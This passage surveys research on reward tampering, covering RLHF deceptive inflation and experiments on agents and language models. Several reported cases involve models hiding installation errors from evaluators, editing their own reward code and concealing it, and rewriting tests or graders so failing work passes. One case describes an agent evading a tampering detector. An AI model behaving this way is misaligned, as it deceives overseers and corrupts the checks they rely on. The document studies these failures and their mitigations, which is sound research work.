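In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to analyse two uninfluenceable designs. In one of these, *direct learning*, the agent's reward depends on the state of the world and on the user's intended reward function, which the agent cannot change. Anything the user says or does is only evidence about that function, so the agent's sole reason to influence this evidence is to make it more informative. This result (Claim 4) assumes that the user's data have no other effect on the world and reveal nothing about how the world works.

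The agent never observes the intended reward function, so it cannot learn from experience how the user's statements relate to it. The designer has to specify this relation, for example by assuming that people usually choose what they prefer. Such an assumption does not hold for data that a fault or the agent itself has altered. Suppose an agent considers two goals equally likely at first and assumes that each message from the user is independently right 90% of the time. After two false messages from a faulty channel, it will be about 99% sure of the wrong goal, even though it had no incentive to cause the fault.

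In the paper's second design, the counterfactual agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and tries to maximise reward under that function. In a version of the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the reward function at first mistakenly favours rocks, and a user corrects it when the agent visits. A standard agent can avoid the user or change the reward function on its own. If the harmless policy is to walk to the user and stay there, the counterfactual agent predicts that the user would have changed the function to favour diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

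This agent can learn how users update reward functions by watching them do it, so the designer doesn't have to specify how messages relate to goals. But it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy. A direct learner may also ignore a good correction if it wrongly considers the correction uninformative.

Both designs leave the agent with a reason to seek information, and Everitt and colleagues point out that it might forcefully interrogate the user to get it. Suppose the user wants either rocks or diamonds, with equal probability, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for bringing the right one. If it guesses, it earns 0.5 on average. If it asks politely and gets a correct answer 90% of the time, it earns 0.9 on average. If interrogation always produces the truth, it earns 1. The agent will therefore interrogate the user unless doing so carries an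 extra penalty of at least 0.1.

That penalty can come from the goals themselves. The agent will ask politely if both goals it considers possible count distress to the user as a loss of more than 0.1. If neither does, learning which goal is correct will not give it a reason to ask politely. The incentive is again the value of information, and it resembles the one that led an assistant in Emmons and colleagues' model to falsify what a person saw in order to learn her preferences.

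### Rewards the agent cannot see

The designs above assume that feedback eventually arrives. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy studies what an agent can learn when its reward depends on things it does not perceive. For example, someone in Dominica who gives money to prevent malaria in Africa may never see the result.

Kosoy shows that some such problems are impossible to learn. For example, suppose two actions lead to two different states that always look the same to the agent. Under one hypothesis, the first state is worth 1 and the second 0, and under the other, the values are reversed. The agent can't find out by experiment which hypothesis is true, although the best action depends on it. If the hypotheses are equally likely, the agent earns 0.5 per step on average whatever it does, while an agent that knew which was true would earn 1.

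A belief-based reward would give this agent 0.5 at every step, which is the correct expected value. A comparison agent with the same belief-based reward would also get 0.5, so the first agent would seem to be doing as well as possible despite its loss.

Kosoy's remedy is to assign rewards only to differences that could show up in some observation. For any such reward function, there is an experiment that gives an estimate, correct on average, of the reward at the moment the experiment began. Running the experiment may reduce later reward. In one example, an agent uses levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a box. It can open a shutter to look, but this makes the machinery move chaotically, which ruins the paperclips. The agent should therefore look occasionally while it learns to use the levers, and then keep the shutter closed. It prefers not to observe its success, even though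 it has no interest in a false observation.

The remedy excludes some reasonable goals. If an agent receives the same blank observation forever after it is destroyed, all outcomes after that point look the same to it and must have the same reward. So a bodyguard robot could not prefer a sacrifice that saves someone to one that fails.

A simpler case is the *monitored Markov decision process*, in which the agent sees the state of the world but not always its reward. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. The environment generates a reward for every action, but a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the robot sees it. The robot's actions can also affect the monitor. The robot's task is to maximise the rewards that the environment generates,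 seen or unseen, plus any rewards or penalties for using the monitor.

Under the monitored definition, the reward depends on the state, even when the agent cannot see the reward. A robot that spills water therefore receives the same reward, say −1, whether or not anyone is at home. If it treated missing feedback as 0, it would gain 1 by breaking the sensor before the spill. Under the monitored definition, breaking the sensor gains it nothing.

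The definition specifies what the agent should maximise but not how to learn it. A common way to explore is to assume that anything unknown is good until experience shows otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) shows how this fails when the agent has to press a button, at a penalty, to see what coins are worth. Without pressing it, the agent cannot tell a small coin from a large one, so it treats both as equally promising and keeps taking the small coin because it is closer. To learn the best policy, it must first accept less reward by pressing the button.

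Some rewards may never become visible. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls the extreme case, where the agent never sees any reward, "hopeless", because any policy could be the best one. For less extreme cases, *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) has the agent assume the worst about rewards it can't see. In the paper's example, gold is up and a snake is to the right. To the left is either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. After enough attempts to find out, it assumes the left holds a snake and goes up for the gold.

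Pessimism alone could stop the agent from looking for rewards that are hard, but possible, to observe. The algorithm therefore alternates between pursuing reward and trying to observe rewards it has not seen. Kazemipour and colleagues prove a limit on how much experience it needs to get close to the best worst-case policy. The algorithm learned faster than an earlier method in more than 48 tests.

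The theory assumes that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it shows either the real reward or nothing. In the two-drawer example, the agent could cover the camera with a black cloth but not with a picture of a diamond. With a truthful monitor, an agent that assumes the worst has no reason to hide a reward it has not yet seen. Once it knows what its actions are worth, it may still turn the monitor off to avoid the penalty for using it, which would matter to an owner who wanted to keep watching.

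### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A human evaluator is not a truthful monitor in this sense, because a person who lacks information still gives an opinion. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of an AI system's attempts at a task. A program uses their choices to estimate how good each attempt is, and the system learns to produce attempts with high estimates. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the evaluators see only part of each attempt.

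Let G be the true total reward of an attempt. A standard model assumes that a person prefers attempt 1 to attempt 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂)))

where β measures how consistently they choose the better one. If they see everything, enough comparisons reveal G up to an added constant, which does not affect the best policy. If they see only part, they compare what they *believe* the attempts are worth, given what they saw. RLHF then infers this apparent worth, G_obs, and trains the system to maximise it. The reward is belief-based, but the belief is someone else's, and the system can influence it by choosing what that person sees.

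Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages in the log that the evaluator reads. Suppose an installation works half the time. Success is worth 2, a visible failure −1, and a hidden failure −2, because the user will take longer to discover it. Not trying is worth 0. Success always appears in the log. If the log is empty, the evaluator assigns probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to the assistant not having tried.

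| Policy | True average | Apparent average, p = 0.25 | Apparent average, p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not try | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Install and show errors | **0.5** | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | **0.75** | 0.25 |

The assistant learns to hide errors whenever p is below 0.5. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*: the assistant makes the evaluator overestimate its results more than the truly best policy would, and so looks better. In their simulation of the example, the assistant switched to showing its errors at exactly the point the theory predicted.

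A more suspicious evaluator removes the incentive here but can create the opposite one. Suppose an installation always works and is silent by default. It is worth 2, or 1.5 if the assistant prints a long record the user would rather not read. If the evaluator thinks silence is equally likely to mean success or no attempt, silence appears to be worth 1, so the assistant prints the record. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting describing past work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. If the evaluator is instead 90% sure that silence means success, silence appears to be worth 1.8, but doing nothing is also silent and looks just as good, so no level of trust gives the assistant a reason to prefer the quiet installation to both alternatives.

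Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures occurs whenever RLHF and the true reward favour different policies, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. For any policy, the apparent average reward minus the true average equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The policy RLHF favours has a higher apparent average and a lower true average than the truly best policy, so this difference is larger for the policy RLHF favours. That policy must therefore have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both. The difference would disappear if the evaluator knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, which Lang and colleagues regard as unrealistic.

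One remedy is to give the learning program information about what evaluators can see and what they believe about the rest. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose a worse policy, this correction led to the best policy in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. The correction can fail because different goals may produce identical feedback. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the program can infer only the average value of the two cases from the evaluator's choices. If the evaluator considers them equally likely and the average is 2, the separate values might be 2 and 2, or −96 and 100. If the program inferred the second pair, with 100 for suppressing errors, it would train the assistant to suppress them.

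When the feedback determines the goal, small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. But nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every detail of a complex system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features they care about, or combining many low-effort evaluations with a few high-effort ones in which people see everything.

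Lang and colleagues also suggest letting evaluators ask the AI system what happened. This requires a way to extract the system's knowledge without relying on it to report honestly. Researchers call this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, and it was unsolved when Lang and colleagues wrote. The probes that Prasad and colleagues used in 2026 are a limited step in this direction, because training them requires checking enough of the system's claims by other means.

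## What trained agents do

A trained agent may fail to find a form of tampering that would increase its reward, or settle into one that doesn't. Experimenters can tell these cases apart only if they know what an optimal agent would have done.

### Early demonstrations

*DQN agent in toy control problem*, a page on gwern.net, implements a small test that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2015. A robot pushes six blocks around a grid with a hole in one corner. Each block that goes into the hole earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. As in the box-pushing gridworld described earlier, the designer wants only one block in the hole, and a camera ends the simulation when it detects one going in, but a block in the bottom row can obstruct its view.

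The agent is a deep Q-network, which does Q-learning with a neural network. Its behaviour was hard to interpret, but it seemed to learn to push a block into the hole within 3,000 actions, and to push another block into the bottom row first by 30,000. Blocking the camera is optimal if the agent counts only the rewards it gets before the simulation ends. But each simulation starts with a block three pushes from the hole and the robot right behind it, so an agent that also counted rewards from later simulations could earn more per action by never blocking the camera.

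The gridworld in *MONA* is a later version of this test, in which the agent loses 0.01 at each step. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so this penalty never outweighs the reward for a second box, and blocking the camera is optimal whenever it lets the agent score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that agents given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes. Agents trained on immediate approval from a perfect overseer never did, and they completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, the best agent never blocked the camera but did the task only 11.9% of the time. Heath's agents trained for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so they may have avoided tampering because they had learned very little.

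In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a simulated 3D world where the agent reads its latest reward from the distance between two movable blocks. In one task, the agent should gather small apples worth 1 each and then open a door to a large apple worth 10. A standard agent ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around. This earned it more observed reward than gathering apples would have, because moving the blocks changed the reading by far more than any apple could.

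A companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), tested a form of decoupled feedback in the same world. The agents receive a rating of how good an action is in the long run, and try to maximise only the next rating. In the decoupled version, the agent takes one action but receives a rating for another, which it draws independently from the same policy. If moving the blocks raises every rating by the same amount, it raises the rating of whichever action the agent asked about, so on average training doesn't reinforce moving the blocks.

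| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent, reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Rating for the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Rating for an independently drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard agent, secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had no reason to tamper, so its 6% gives a rough baseline for accidental contact with the blocks. The agent in the second row tampered only when it came across the blocks while gathering apples, because it gained nothing from a detour to them. Uesato and colleagues generated the ratings with a network that had already learned the task from the true reward, which designers of real systems would not have.

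### An agent that can reset its own needs

In these early tests, the agents that tampered earned high observed reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents that tampered but scored poorly even on their own reward.

Most of the experiments use DoorKey, a small maze in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal at step t earns 1 − 0.9t/640. An untrained agent rarely gets there, so Metoyer adds a second reward modelled on bodily drives such as hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows by a small amount at every step. A new view reduces the first need by 0.1, and picking something up or opening a door reduces the matching need to zero. The agent's overall drive is

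D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

where the h's are the three needs. At each step, the agent receives the fall in D as a reward, or loses reward if D rises.

In some runs, Metoyer also gave the agent an action that sets all three needs to zero. The action changes the needs used to calculate the reward but not the rule for calculating it, so Metoyer classes it as tampering with the reward function's input, in Everitt and colleagues' sense.

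However often the agent uses this action, it cannot collect much. When the rewards from an episode of T steps are added up, all the intermediate values of D cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T ≤ D₀ = 3 × 0.5² = 0.75

Pressing the reset at the start earns the full 0.75. If the needs then grow by 1/160 per step for ten steps with nothing to relieve them, D rises to about 0.012 and the agent loses that much reward, which a second press only restores. Discounting does not raise the cap, because each loss comes before the gain that offsets it.

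An agent that never reaches the goal therefore earns at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer found the shortest solution to each of 200 random layouts of the maze and calculated what an agent would earn by following it and pressing the reset either once, at the start, or twice, at the start and just before the goal. At the growth rates used in the tampering experiments, the better of these two plans earned at least 1.46 on every layout. Metoyer also computed the exact optimal policy for a simplified maze, which was to press the reset once or twice and then go to the goal. Pressing was worth only 0.012 or 0.048 more than never pressing, depending on how fast the needs grew, because picking up the key and opening the door relieve two of the needs anyway.

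Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that adjusts a policy directly in small steps, both with and without rescaling the feedback in each batch of experience to a standard size. Each setting had 20 training runs. In the table, a run is solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training. KeyCorridor is a second maze, in which the agent must find a key and fetch a ball from behind a locked door.

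| Maze | Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey, the extra reward raised the success rate when agents could not tamper with it and lowered it when they could. Agents that received the extra reward succeeded in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and 2 of 80 with it. With rescaling, agents that received only the task reward succeeded in 11 of 20 runs.

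The failed agents used the reset on about 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the setting, while an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would use it on 14%. Their other choices also remained close to random. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one episode in six. When Metoyer replayed the trained policies on the 200 test layouts, they typically earned about 0.7, less than half of what the better solutions earned. Judged by their own reward, these agents had failed to learn the better policy rather than preferred tampering to the task.

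Metoyer offers an untested explanation. A random agent presses the reset about once every seven steps, which is enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the 0.75. Training then mostly teaches it when to press, and the frequent small rewards may mask the occasional reward for reaching the goal. The training logs are consistent with this explanation. The agents reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs, typically within the first 30,000 of 2 million steps. Of the 77 runs in which they reached it but later failed, only 7 showed signs of learning to reach it before declining. Burda and colleagues' curious agents had a similar problem with a television that slowed them down, but their reward from it had no cap.

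### The price of a press

Metoyer then added a penalty for each press. In the simplified maze with the slower growth rate, an optimal agent stops using the reset when the penalty exceeds about 0.011 per press.

| Price per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

A short calculation suggests why a penalty of 0.1 per press worked so much better than 0.01. If nothing else relieves the needs, a press earns more than the 0.01 penalty once about 10 steps have passed since the last press, but more than the 0.1 penalty only after about 30 steps. With the larger penalty, frequent pressing loses reward immediately, so an agent can learn to avoid it without looking far ahead. The first press of an episode still earns 0.65 after the penalty, and in 7 of the 20 runs the agent pressed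 at least once per episode on average. Agents also took longer to learn the task with this penalty than without a reset.

This result contradicted Metoyer's prediction that, with a penalty of 0.1 for tampering, 17 of the 20 agents would keep tampering and only 3 would solve the maze. In all, nine of the study's 23 hypotheses failed. One concerned an ordinary form of reward hacking, in which the agent repeatedly drops the key and picks it up again to relieve the same need. In DoorKey without a reset, 18 of 20 agents did this when the needs grew by 1/30 a step. Metoyer expected the same in KeyCorridor, but agents there did it only early in training and later stopped. It was a poor policy even in DoorKey, because the other two needs kept growing in the meantime.

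The study covers two small mazes and one learning algorithm. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages PPO to act randomly, which could matter a great deal because the failed agents act almost randomly. Metoyer did not calculate what solving the 200 layouts would earn until after the experiments. The calculation also assumes an agent that sees the whole maze, while the trained agents saw only a 7 × 7 patch. Metoyer recorded most of the predictions before training, but the only evidence for the dates is Metoyer's own statement.

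### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting studied a case in which tampering clearly is optimal. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that some action always produces an observed reward of 1, whatever the state of the world. They also assume that the agent can take this action at any time, and that no honest action has an expected reward above some limit r, which is less than 1. An agent that manipulates its reward at every step then earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total. If it takes one honest action first, it earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

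1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r

This is above zero for any discount factor γ, so the optimal agent always manipulates its reward. The result depends on manipulation always working and carrying no penalty. In the two-drawer example, using the tape carries a penalty, so an agent that is nearly sure of its choice of drawer leaves the camera uncovered.

A language model that sets its own grade meets the assumptions exactly. Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles in a sentence. They compared three arrangements:

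- *Control*: the reward is an external score for the answer.
- *Honest*: the model also grades its own answer, but the reward is still the external score.
- *Selfgrade*: the model's grade is its reward.

Under Selfgrade, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external reward, its accuracy was about 0.20. The grades for summaries exceeded the real scores by about 0.92 under Selfgrade and by about 0.55 under Honest, where a high grade earned nothing. Both arrangements use the same prompts, so letting the grade set the reward accounts for only the difference, about 0.37. On film reviews, the excess under Selfgrade was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that manipulation looks more attractive when the model is unsure of doing the task well.

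Mistral inflated its grades for arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat manipulation and the task as two sources of reward that add together. But under Selfgrade, a right answer neither raises nor lowers the reward, so Mistral could simply have kept an ability it had before training.

### Altered rewards, altered tests and ordinary exploits

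The model in the Selfgrade experiment only had to write down a number that its trainers had asked for, whereas the model in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) had to edit code. The paper reports that training first rewarded the model for echoing a user's political views, then moved on to tasks such as marking unfinished checklist items as done. Finally, the model received a copy of its own training code, including the function that calculated its reward. It altered that function in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful never altered the function in 100,000 trials.

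Editing the reward code is reward function tampering, not observation tampering. It would have earned the model more reward, but the researchers never trained the model in that setting, so the result is about what the model carried over from easier forms of cheating. Training it not to flatter users made the tampering much rarer but did not eliminate it. The researchers had also told the model it was in training and given it a hidden place to plan.

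In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted Leike and colleagues' toy worlds to text. Their version of the tomato garden, with its bucket, tests for observation tampering. They ran four models from 2025 in it without any training on the task.

| Model | Observed score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
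| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Three of the models spent some time under the bucket, since that is the only place where the tomatoes can look better than they are. Staying there would have maximized the observed score, but none of the models came close to the maximum. The prompts didn't mention the tomatoes' purpose or the scoring, so a model may have stepped on the square without knowing what the square did.

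Çağatan and Zhao trained models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters on two other worlds, but these test for ordinary reward hacking. In the boat race, the models learned to move back and forth over a single arrow tile. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached an observed score of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without training, had an observed score of 24. The exploit therefore earned no more than completing laps, but the trained models found it first and never tried a full lap.

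In the second world, a shortcut carries a punishment only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to use it when unsupervised, which does earn more. Feedback on individual steps, a longer memory and prompts that encouraged exploration did not prevent the exploits in the worlds where Çağatan and Zhao tested these measures.

Many of the other recent cases come from programming tasks, because a program's tests usually run on the same machine as the model's code. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that were allowed to edit their own tests during reinforcement learning and replaced the checks with print statements that always passed. This earned full reward whether or not the solution worked, so it was an optimal policy, but it earned more than honest work only on problems that the model could not reliably solve. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) collects similar cases from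 other researchers, including one in which a model replaced the whole evaluator with one that accepted every submission. ImpossibleBench is a set of tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Models did this by changing the tests or redefining "equals".

These tricks differ in whether they tamper with the reward function, its input, or neither. A model that rewrites a test changes the rule used to judge its work. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a file that a model can submit alongside its program to make the report show failing tests as passed. The tests still work, and if the reward depends on the report, this is close to taping a picture over a camera. The same paper describes a program that returns an object that counts as equal to anything. This case is harder to classify, because the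 test's code is intact but relies on a comparison that the model has written. A program that stores the expected answers tampers with neither the tests nor the report, so it is ordinary reward hacking.

The effects of tampering can also outlast a single task. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) considers agents that repeatedly rewrite the software around them, including code that evaluates their work. Later versions inherit these changes, so tampering once can raise the score in every later round. The picture over the camera had the same effect when the two-drawer agent expected many rounds.

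### Prices, separate graders and caps

A penalty for tampering deterred Metoyer's agents because they could not press the reset without incurring it. Uesato and colleagues penalised tampering less directly, by training a neural network to recognise it. They reduced the agent's reward when the network flagged possible tampering, and ended the episode when it rated tampering highly likely. In recordings of an ordinary agent, the detector caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes and escaped the detector in 46%.

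*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) studies a robot that can carry four patches of dirt to a bin or hide them under rugs. The robot's sensor does not detect hidden dirt, and it counts a patch as clean once the robot picks it up, even if the patch never reaches the bin. The rise in the sensor's score over an episode therefore equals the number of patches delivered plus the number hidden or still held at the end. Because hiding dirt and holding it are the only two ways to cheat, Osei could penalize every form of cheating. A penalty for both covers exactly the difference between the rise in the sensor's score and the number of patches delivered.

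A deep Q-network trained without the penalty reached a sensor score of 23 out of 24 and delivered nothing. Another network, trained with the penalty, reached the same score, hid nothing and delivered two patches. Hiding dirt had little advantage to begin with. In tests on 20 random layouts, hand-written honest and cheating policies averaged 23.9 and 24.0 on the sensor, although cheating was quicker. The second network also learned from examples of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch, so the penalty may not fully explain its behavior. Osei trained both networks on a single layout, and the published figures differ on whether the first network cleared two patches or three.

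If the agent can't reach the grader, developers don't have to list and penalize every trick. *Who Grades the Agent?* proposes giving the agent and the grader separate access rights in programming tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* uses a strict evaluator that blocks the known tricks by never loading the model's extra files and by comparing the program's output as plain text. *From Rebound to Remedy* develops a way to reduce cheating by intervening in the model's internal activity, but acknowledges that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler. A separate grader cannot stop a model from storing answers it already has. Africa and Ting warn that a model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, if it has learned that people may use them to decide whether to deploy it.

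A cap on the reward removes a different incentive, which is to collect bonuses repeatedly instead of finishing the task. In one of Metoyer's comparisons, the agent received a fixed bonus for each event, such as picking up the key, with no limit on repeats. In all 20 runs, it picked things up about 297 times an episode and earned about 77 in bonuses. Reaching the goal was worth at most 1, so abandoning the task was the better policy. The cap of 0.75 made completing the task the better policy, but PPO still failed to learn the task when the agent could press the reset.

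A follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), used a computer search to choose a capped reward. The search tested 240 combinations of needs and kept those that helped agents learn two mazes that had no reset. With one of the selected rewards, agents solved DoorKey in 20 of 20 runs. When Metoyer added a free reset, they solved it in only 4 of 20, compared with 8 of 20 for agents that received the task reward alone. Here too, abandoning the maze was a mistake by the agents' own reward, because they could earn at most 0.64 without reaching the goal, but about 1.6 before discounting if they pressed the reset once and reached the goal in 26 steps. This time, Metoyer published the test plan before the search began, predicting that learning would collapse if pressing the reset at the start of an episode earned a positive reward. Under the selected reward, it earned about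 0.64. Metoyer recommends including any foreseeable exploit in the environments used to select a reward, because the search can only reject a reward for weaknesses that appear in those environments.
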